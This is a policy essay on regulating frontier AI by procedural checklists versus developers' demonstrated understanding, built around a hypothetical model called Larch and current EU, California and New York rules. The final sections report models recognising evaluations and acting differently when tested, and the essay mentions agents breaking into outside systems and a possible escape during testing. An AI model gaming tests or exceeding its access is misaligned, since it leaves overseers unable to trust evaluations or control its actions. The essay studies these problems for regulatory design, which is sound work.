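# Regulating AI by Demonstrated Developer Understanding versus Procedural Checklists

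## Checking steps or checking understanding

AI regulators can set two kinds of requirement for developers. A developer meets a procedural rule by completing specified steps, such as keeping certain documents, running certain tests or reporting incidents. It meets an understanding standard only by showing that it can explain and predict the system behaviour that matters for safety. Regulators of offshore oil, aviation, nuclear power and banking have already faced some version of this choice. In AI, it mostly concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

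Suppose a company wants to sell access to Larch, a new frontier model it has trained. Larch writes software, answers questions in chemistry and biology, and can operate a computer for hours on a customer's behalf. A regulator could ask the company, "Did you run the required tests?" An official can answer that by checking whether the test reports are in the file. The regulator could also ask, "Why do you expect Larch to behave safely in situations you have not tested?" To answer that, the company has to give reasons, and someone at the agency has to be able to judge whether they are good.

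### How AI models come to behave as they do

In ordinary software a programmer writes the instructions, so if a bank's payment system wrongly rejects a transfer, an engineer can usually find the line of code responsible. A model like Larch has no such line because it is a neural network, made of millions or billions of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, transforms them and passes the result on. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, scores its output with a formula called a loss function, and slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between units to improve the score. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the network's layout, the data and the loss function, but they do not write the resulting behaviour. Small changes in the set-up can cause "wild fluctuations in model outcomes" (Coglianese and Crum, 2025, *Leashes, not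 guardrails*).

Developers learn what their models can do largely by testing them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, warn that even testing does not always reveal what a system can do. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in 2023 called predicting the abilities of an untrained model "a fun guessing game". The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, still describes the way models acquire capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

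The distinction between checking steps and checking understanding matters more for AI than for most engineered products. Calculating the load a bridge will bear is part of building it, so a firm that cannot do this has skipped a step. But a firm can follow every normal step in training Larch and still be unable to say why the model refuses one request and grants another, because those steps do not produce that knowledge.

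It does produce a model that people can test. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, judged from its outputs. Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual sequence. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design stand-in tasks for those harms, try hard to get the model to do the tasks, and take some action if it succeeds. The action often depends on a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra duties or safeguards. Larch might cross one by guiding a novice through the difficult stages of growing a pathogen.

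If Larch fails the stand-in tasks, the company will want to conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability. According to Barnett and Thiergart, that follows only if the evaluators thought of every relevant route to harm, any model that could do the dangerous task would also pass the stand-in tasks, and the evaluators drew out everything Larch could do. A company can run every test on a regulator's list without having grounds to believe any of these things. Both kinds of rule can therefore use the same evaluation, but a regulator applying a procedural rule checks only that it took place, while an understanding standard also requires the company to defend what it infers from the result.

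### Where the two kinds of rule sit among the types of regulation

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. Technology-based rules, which most people call prescriptive, apply while the firm is acting and specify equipment or steps. Performance-based rules apply to the output and specify a result. Management-based rules apply to planning and require the firm to study its own hazards and write its own controls.

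Food safety is their clearest case of management-based regulation. American meat inspectors had long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does little to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to analyse the hazards at each stage of processing, identify the points where they could control them, set a limit for each point, and plan what to do when a reading exceeded it. Plants chose their own limits and methods. Inspectors could read the plans and records and take their own samples, but plants did not need advance approval of their plans.

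Coglianese and Lazer find that the case for management-based regulation is strongest where firms differ greatly or change quickly, so that no single technical rule fits them, and where government cannot easily measure the outputs it cares about. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI meets both conditions. They recommend management-based regulation in which firms plan, test, monitor and revise under outside audit.

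Another label is goal-based regulation, which Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001) illustrate with a cliff in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*. A prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high at the edge, while a goal-based rule requires that people "shall be prevented from falling over the edge" and lets the operator choose the method, provided it justifies that choice. The table applies each type to Larch.

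| Type of rule | What the rule fixes | An older example | What it might demand for Larch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive (technology-based) | The equipment or the steps | A one-metre rail at a cliff edge | A specified filter on questions about pathogens |
| Performance-based | A measurable result | A limit on sulphur dioxide emissions | Refusal of 99% of the dangerous requests in a set test |
| Management-based | The firm's planning | A meat plant's hazard plan | A written risk plan, with a review every six months |
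| Goal-based | An aim, with the method left to the firm | No one falls off the cliff | A justified claim that Larch gives no real help to a would-be bioterrorist |

An understanding standard does not have its own row. The closest matches are in the last two rows, which the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) puts in a single class. The report sorts rules by whether they require means or ends, and by whether they target one contributor to a risk ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). Its "macro-means" class includes management-based rules, goal-based rules, and rules that require a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Rules in this class make a firm confront its overall risk, but they do not require a measured drop in accidents, which would be nearly impossible to show for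 rare catastrophes.

A rule can be management-based without requiring a developer to understand its system. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, another of the cases in Coglianese and Lazer, requires firms to write plans for using less of them and to have an authorised planner certify each plan, but it does not require firms to carry the plans out. Larch's maker could comply with a similar law for AI while understanding very little about Larch. To count as an understanding standard, a requirement must let the regulator reject a submission because the explanation in it is wrong or too thin, even when every required part is present.

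Without that power, management rules tend to become procedural. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) complains that compliance with the detailed governance duties in the European Union's AI Act "tends to become a binary tick-box activity". *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a synthesis of earlier studies of company practice, describes "symbolic compliance", in which a firm adopts the documents and reviews that satisfy the regulator but otherwise carries on as before. It recommends making firms justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found, which moves partway towards an understanding standard.

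Procedural rules still have advantages. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with judging safety arguments. Rules are usually public and short, officials can enforce them consistently, and developers know what they must do. Judging an argument takes expertise and leaves room for favouritism, and some bad arguments will get through. But Penny and colleagues point out that prescriptive rules lock in what was best practice when they were written. They also shift responsibility away from firms, because if a firm follows every rule and an accident still happens, the rules look deficient rather than the firm.

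Much of this disagreement depends on whether anybody knows which steps make a system safe. Where experts know, a regulator should simply require those steps. Buhl and colleagues think experts probably don't know this for frontier AI, because the systems are new, change fast and are "not mechanistically understood".

The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* finds that pure versions of either approach are rare, and the Transportation Research Board committee notes that the regime for one industry can contain hundreds of separate commands of different designs. A label should therefore describe a particular provision rather than a whole regime. A single AI law might require a company to report incidents within days, which is purely procedural, and also to satisfy a regulator that its safeguards are adequate. Whether the second requirement is procedural depends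 on what the regulator accepts as an answer.

### Good results without knowing why

An understanding standard differs in kind from even a strict performance standard because it concerns why a model behaves as it does. Suppose evaluators give Larch 10,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. It passes any performance standard built on that test, whether it has learned to recognise dangerous requests or only the phrasing that the test's writers happened to favour. The difference appears later, when a customer asks in another language or spreads one request over ten conversations. Under an understanding standard, the company would need some ground for believing that Larch recognises dangerous requests and not just the test's phrasing.

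Test results alone can rule out only failure rates above a limit that depends on the number of tests. If Larch mishandles a dangerous request with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 10,000 tests without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3 in 10,000. If customers sent a million such requests a day, Larch could still mishandle about 300 of them.

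A company cannot practically show that the risk of a catastrophe is acceptably low from a clean record alone. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. To show that its risk is below that threshold, a company relying only on its record would need about 30 million model-years of accident-free operation. Penny and colleagues found a similar limit in air traffic software, where they regarded testing as convincing only up to about 100,000 hours between failures, or just over eleven years. For the most critical functions, the draft British rules they describe called for a second, independent line of argument.

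The arithmetic also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is a weak assumption for current models. Some can now tell an evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, according to the report announcement *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026). Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. If Larch has it, ten million more tests of the same sort might add almost no evidence about how it behaves in real use.

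Performance standards are still useful for some products. Coglianese and Crum think it reasonable to hold an AI-assisted car brake to the same test as any other brake. The task is narrow and the result measurable, so a regulator can often do without an explanation of how the brake works. Performance standards are harder to apply when nobody can list a product's uses. Gaétan Caron, a Canadian energy regulator, made a related point about oil wells when he told a parliamentary committee that a person can keep to the speed limit and still not be driving safely (testimony on openparliament.ca). His agency wanted each operator to prove that its solution was safe for the particular well.

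### Three things called understanding

People who ask developers to understand their models mean different things by it. Some mean knowing which computations inside the network produce a given behaviour. Interpretability, the research field that studies this, has had successes, such as the discovery of small mechanisms called induction heads that help explain how language models pick up a pattern from the text in front of them. However, a safety regulator would mostly want to know that something is absent, for instance that Larch contains no mechanism for deceiving its operators. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that whether interpretability can support credible claims of that sort is "currently largely unsolved", even for models whose internals anyone may inspect.

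Others use "understanding" to mean the ability to predict what a model will do in new conditions. This doesn't require knowing the model's inner workings, just as harbour masters could forecast tides from tables long before anyone could explain them. It is also the easiest kind of understanding to check, because the company can write down its forecasts, somebody else can run the tests, and the two sides can compare results. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has proposed that regulators test developers' understanding directly. Barnett and Thiergart found in 2024 that evaluators had no track record of forecasting what future models will be able to do, and warned that a new training method could make even a good track record unreliable.

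A third meaning of understanding is knowing the limits of what one knows. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing a dark road in Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not consistently classify her as a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plans might have led to more testing at night. A company that knew it had little evidence of how its cars performed after dark could also have driven them only in daylight, without learning anything more about the network. Bank regulators similarly expect lenders to know the limits of the models they rely on.

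A regulator does not need all of these for every decision, and for some it needs none. Whether the company kept its logs and reported an incident on time is a matter of procedure. Prediction matters most when the regulator is deciding whether to let the public use Larch. If the worry is that people will misuse the model, tests can support a prediction reasonably well. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators can have deeper access to the model than any customer will, including to versions without safety training. If Larch cannot help evaluators make a weapon, it probably cannot help a customer with less access.

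Letting Larch run unsupervised inside a hospital's network is harder to justify, because the worry is then what the model might do on its own. Barnett and Thiergart see no present way to show that tests have revealed everything it could do. If it may also behave differently when tested, good test results prove even less. The regulator would want evidence about the model's inner workings, and without it would have to rely on restrictions that hold whatever Larch does. Some knowledge of the inner workings also matters after an accident, when the company says it has fixed the fault, because retraining can remove the visible symptom and leave the cause in place.

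A regulator needs knowledge of limits to write the terms of a permission: which uses it covers, what the company must monitor, and when it lapses. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the safety argument allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and added tools, and the developer must make a new argument if improvement exceeds that margin. A company can state the limits of what it knows even when it cannot explain its model. If it says, "We have not tested Larch on tasks longer than a day, and we do not know what it would do," the regulator has little reason to approve longer tasks but can set the limit at one day.

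## What current AI rules make developers do

Suppose Larch's maker plans to sell the model in Europe and the United States in December 2026. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, already apply to the company. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of these laws' requirements are procedural. The laws also make the company give some reasons for its decisions, but only EU officials can act on a bad reason, and they have had that power only since August 2026.

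### What brings Larch into scope

All three laws identify the models they cover mainly by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual calculations a computer performs. According to Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, the EU's safety duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOPs, unless the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, grants a waiver. SB 53 begins at 10²⁶ FLOPs, ten times as much, and applies its stricter duties only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

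New York adopted the same test as California, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. The EU can also designate a smaller model that it thinks poses a systemic risk. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the American threshold and about fifteen between the two thresholds, so the EU's rules cover considerably more models. If Larch took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to train and its maker earned $10 billion last year, all of these rules apply to it, though a regulator can learn little from the FLOP count about what Larch can do.

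The AI Act gives makers of the most advanced models four duties, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act covers these duties briefly, and the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed this chapter, while Meta declined. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that such a company should expect more questions.

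The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on sale before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Larch does not get this extension, and its maker has signed the Code.

### From the first document to the first incident

The company must first write a policy that the Code calls a Safety and Security Framework. The framework sets out how the company will assess risks, its capability thresholds, and the safeguards required at each threshold. The company must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest threshold any of them has reached so far, and state the assumptions behind the estimate. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before the model's release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy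 within five business days of approving it.

The Code then requires evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art", including open-ended testing for unanticipated behaviour. Outside evaluators must take part unless Larch is similar to a model already accepted as safe or the company cannot find qualified ones. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access, and that they may also need a version of the model with few safeguards.

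By the day of release, the company must send the AI Office a Model Report. It must contain all the test results that bear on systemic risk, the known weaknesses of the safeguards, and at least five randomly chosen samples of Larch's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let an official compare the company's reading of a test with what Larch did. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report, including the test results, can arrive up to fifteen business days late. An interim report that includes the company's reasons for releasing the model must still arrive on time.

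California requires less. Larch's maker must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website. According to De's *California Enacts SB 53*, it must also post a report before making a new frontier model available to anyone outside the company. Normally every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. SB 53 does not require outside testing. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for third-party evaluation in July 2025 and then removed it, so a company only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator.

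California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows the company to redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. The company must then describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years.

Suppose that a month after its release, Larch breaks into another company's network while working for a customer. Under the Code, Larch's developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that Larch was involved. The deadline would be two days if Larch had seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, ten if someone had died, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights or property.

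California gives developers fifteen days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a break-in that hurts nobody may not be reportable there unless, for instance, Larch deceived its developer to get around its controls. New York will allow 72 hours.

### Steps, results and reasons

The table sorts the main duties by what the company has to do to meet them. New York's law closely resembles California's but requires faster reporting and a more detailed framework.

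| Kind of duty | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to complete | Notify the Commission, write a framework, run evaluations, send a Model Report, report incidents | Publish a framework and a pre-release report, send summaries of internal risk, report incidents |
| Results to reach | Keep risks "acceptable" by criteria the company sets, with safeguards that withstand attack | Keep the promises in the company's own framework |
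| Reasons to give | Justify the criteria and the decision to proceed, and say what would undermine the justification | Justify redactions and material changes to the framework |

The middle row contains no number that a regulator chose. Neither law sets, for example, a maximum rate at which Larch may help with a dangerous request. The Code requires the company's risk levels to be measurable and at least one to be higher than any the model has reached, but the company decides where to set them.

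The Code's requirements to give reasons are more substantial. Measure 7.2 requires "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For Larch, the company might write that the model cannot guide a novice through growing a pathogen, but that this conclusion would no longer hold if customers connected Larch to laboratory equipment. If a customer then did so, the company would have to revise its report.

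The developer must also leave a safety margin that allows for evaluators failing to draw out everything Larch can do, users defeating the safeguards, and improvements after the tests. The Code mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments as a consideration, so a company with a poor forecasting record ought to leave a larger margin. These clauses require a developer to know the limits of its knowledge, and come closer to an understanding standard than anything else in the three laws.

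The rules do not require the company to know what happens inside its model, Larch. After a serious incident, the Code calls for a "root cause analysis", but in practice the company has to describe only Larch's outputs and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguard that failed. It could be a complete answer to say that the customer's instructions got past the company's filter, even if nobody there knows why Larch responded to those instructions by attacking a network.

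### Who can reject a weak reason

Under the Code, a company may proceed with a model only if the company itself has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. It does not need the AI Office's prior approval, so an official might first read Larch's Model Report on the day customers start using Larch.

The European Commission can act after that. On its AI Act help pages, it calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice". If talks fail, it can demand information or access to the model, require a company to reduce risks, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Larch's maker, 3% would be $300 million.

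The company also cannot defend a poor argument by pointing out that it filled in every part of the report, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. In principle, the AI Office can find a complete submission inadequate. But before the Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk, it must have serious and substantiated grounds for concern from its own evaluation of the model. A thin explanation gives officials a reason to investigate, but they must find evidence of danger themselves.

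When these powers took effect, the unit that holds them had 36 staff, according to The Next Web. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the group Pour Demain for at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. A single Model Report may contain dozens of evaluations, and companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless an exception applies. With so few people to read them, the AI Office will probably notice a missing section much more easily than a bad inference.

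Enforcement has started all the same. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for the makers of models that pose systemic risk. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

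By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The Code applies during development, but it requires a Model Report only when a model goes on sale. If Larch escaped during testing, the AI Office might have no written safety argument to examine. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November.

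California has no official with comparable powers. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and summaries but does not approve models. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Giving an honest but weak argument for releasing Larch is not one of these violations.

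This fits the California Legislature's stated goals. In the findings attached to *California SB 53* (2025), it aims for "more transparency" and leaves safety partly to developers "taking due care". The law relies on outsiders to read what companies publish. It also protects employees who report violations, which matters because an employee may be the only person who knows that a published reason is untrue.

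### When a company's promises become law

SB 53 (California Legislature, *California § 22757.12*, 2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The state chooses the topics, including thresholds, security and the use of outside evaluators, but unusually lets the company decide what to commit to on each. If Larch's maker promises outside evaluators twenty days with every new model and gives them ten, it has broken the law. If it promises only that it "may consider" using outside evaluators, it can use none.

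A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to promise little. The law is also too new for anyone to be sure what counts as a violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this as legally unclear.

A company can also change its promises. SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version with a justification, which doesn't need official approval. The old promise binds the company until the change. If Larch's maker has promised to pause at a certain danger level, it breaks the law by continuing past that level. But if it deletes the commitment a week earlier and explains why, it can continue without breaking a promise.

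Anthropic once described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic issued a third version of the policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. SB 53 does not forbid such a change, even to a framework it covers.

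SB 53 may not have covered this policy. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. If that is the document California can enforce, the pause commitments in the older policy were never legally binding there, and Anthropic could drop them without changing its obligations under SB 53. Stelling and colleagues graded the older policy because it was more comprehensive. A company that keeps a full voluntary policy alongside a shorter legal one can put its most ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, where it can't be fined for breaking them.

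Europe's rules give developers less discretion. Because Anthropic signed the Code, it must not proceed when it judges a model's risks unacceptable, whatever its own policy says about pausing. It must also give the AI Office a log of how and why its framework changed. Anthropic sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and could loosen them, but it would have to justify the looser criteria to the AI Office, which can respond.

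Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a commitment. A threshold written in 2024 may have measured the wrong thing, and a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But SB 53 requires the same steps for a sound revision as for one made for the company's convenience, and the only people who compare the explanations are outsiders with no authority over either revision.

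### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI examined how much these documents commit companies to. They graded the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions. Each framework received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with 0% for never mentioning a practice, 25% for covering it partially, and 75% or more for covering it thoroughly. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, a second scored governance, and two more reviewed all 780 scores.

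Scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. The researchers calculated that a company copying the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies leaving out commitments that a competitor has already made. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices scored only 39%, which suggests that nobody in the industry yet has good methods to copy.

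All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they tended to use words such as "severe" without saying what would count. This matters for Europe's demand for reasons, because a company that has not decided how much risk is too much can hardly give a convincing justification that Larch's risk is acceptable. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. However, the scores were based on public documents from before the Commission could enforce anything, and companies may since have given the AI Office more detail in private.

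The grades measure what a company has written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with careful private habits could score below one with better paperwork, and that companies do not always do what they promise. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing them. The grades also depend on whether a practice appears, so a company can score well for defining a danger threshold that is far too high to catch anything. Writing a longer framework would raise its score even if it learned nothing new about its models.

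Rankings depend heavily on this choice of evidence. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, looks at a wider range of company conduct and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's 34% is for the version of its policy that still had the pause commitments.

A low grade is still informative, because it means that outsiders cannot use the document to predict what the company will do or to show later that it broke a commitment. Even a high grade would show only that the document can be used this way, not that the company's reasons are good. Somebody has to check those reasons, and even the reviews that companies volunteer for may not do so. Anthropic scored 75% for external audit, among the best of the twelve, because it committed to outside reviews roughly once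 a year, but its policy limited those reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

### Proposals in Washington and London

American lawmakers have tended to remove provisions that would let an official overrule a developer. According to CSIS, state bills became milder as they advanced. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred companies from deploying models that posed too much risk and required third-party evaluation. The final law, which takes effect in January, does neither. Illinois's SB 315, approved by June 2026, does require outside evaluation. California's earlier SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have been stricter than any of these.

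In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order inviting companies to voluntarily give the federal government access to models before release. The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft includes the main elements of the state laws, which are published frameworks, risk assessment and safeguards, and adds a role for independent verification organisations. It would also block state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed it in that form, it could replace many of the requirements Larch's maker now has to meet in California.

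OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines clause by clause. Companies would have to test for severe risks and "explain why any residual risks are appropriately managed", which is close to the justification Europe's Code requires. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would evaluate each frontier model before release. It could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could still release the model. Outside auditors would check each year whether a company had complied with its obligations, including its own framework.

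Khan worries mainly that Congress could override the state laws with one vote, while the tests and auditors would take years to put in place. There are no agreed methods for measuring some of the risks the blueprint names, such as loss of control over a model, and the blueprint does not define "severe risk."

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Neither California nor New York law gives officials that power over Larch. Officials would still judge Larch mainly by its test results, which can be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

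On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. His office said it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first.

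## When following the procedure misses the danger

A company can comply fully with a procedural rule and still miss the danger the rule was meant to catch, or it can ignore the rule without anyone noticing. New York City has had both problems with Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has regulated the software that employers use to sort job applicants. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls the law the most developed requirement of its kind.

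### Local Law 144

Before using software to score or recommend candidates, an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results, notify applicants and repeat the audit every year. The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.6.

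The law does not set a minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws. The audit does not have to explain the figure either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can calculate the ratio from a spreadsheet of past decisions without learning what the tool rewards in an application. Auditors who checked only whether the process was followed also missed serious faults in the safety argument for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

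Few employers published even this much. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Citywide, employers published only 19 audits in the law's first six months, and only 116 were known by early November 2024.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer needs an audit only if it uses a covered tool, and the city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces or largely outweighs human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own software meets that test. Outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that decides the law does not apply from one that ignores the law, because neither publishes anything.

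The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have investigated but did little. State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). His staff re-examined 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, where the department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

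The department had the most trouble with employers that disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department also did little checking on its own initiative. It therefore relied on complaints, but applicants who do not know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

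The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but it would not make them more informative. An employer could post every required document on time and still not know why its tool favors men.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could recognise the official emissions test. Regulators measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. It turned the emission controls fully on during the test, so the cars passed, but cut them back on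 the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen later said that about 11 million worldwide had the software.

A fixed laboratory test puts every manufacturer under the same conditions, so regulators can compare results and no company can blame a bad result on the weather. But an unchanging test is easy to recognise, and a company that knows exactly what the regulator will measure can improve its results without reducing its pollution. Banks have faced a similar temptation with the models that determine how much capital they must hold.

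Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally met the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much. The state and the federal agency then refused to approve Volkswagen's diesels for the 2016 model year until the company could explain the results. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing the defeat device.

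Regulators had years of good test results from Volkswagen. They learned the truth when they withheld approval because the company could not explain its cars' behaviour, as regulators would under an understanding standard. This depended on someone having measured the cars on the road, because the laboratory results alone gave the company nothing to explain.

### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but an AI model can come to behave differently in tests without its developer intending it, because nobody writes its behaviour directly. Recent models often detect tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, according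 to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Evaluators who relied on such disclosures would have missed nearly all the cases in which the model recognised a test.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which covers newer models, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure. The 96% measures suspicion, not distorted results, because a model can consider the question and get the answer wrong, or get it right and behave no differently.

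Anthropic has tried to measure the distortion more directly. It used interpretability tools to look for internal signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating a situation as a test, then judged whether those signs were connected to something the model chose to do. It found such a connection in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's choices changed. A regulator cannot tell from the 43% figure whether Mythos 5.2 behaves better or worse in real use than in the audit, or by how much.

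The problem extends beyond Anthropic. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

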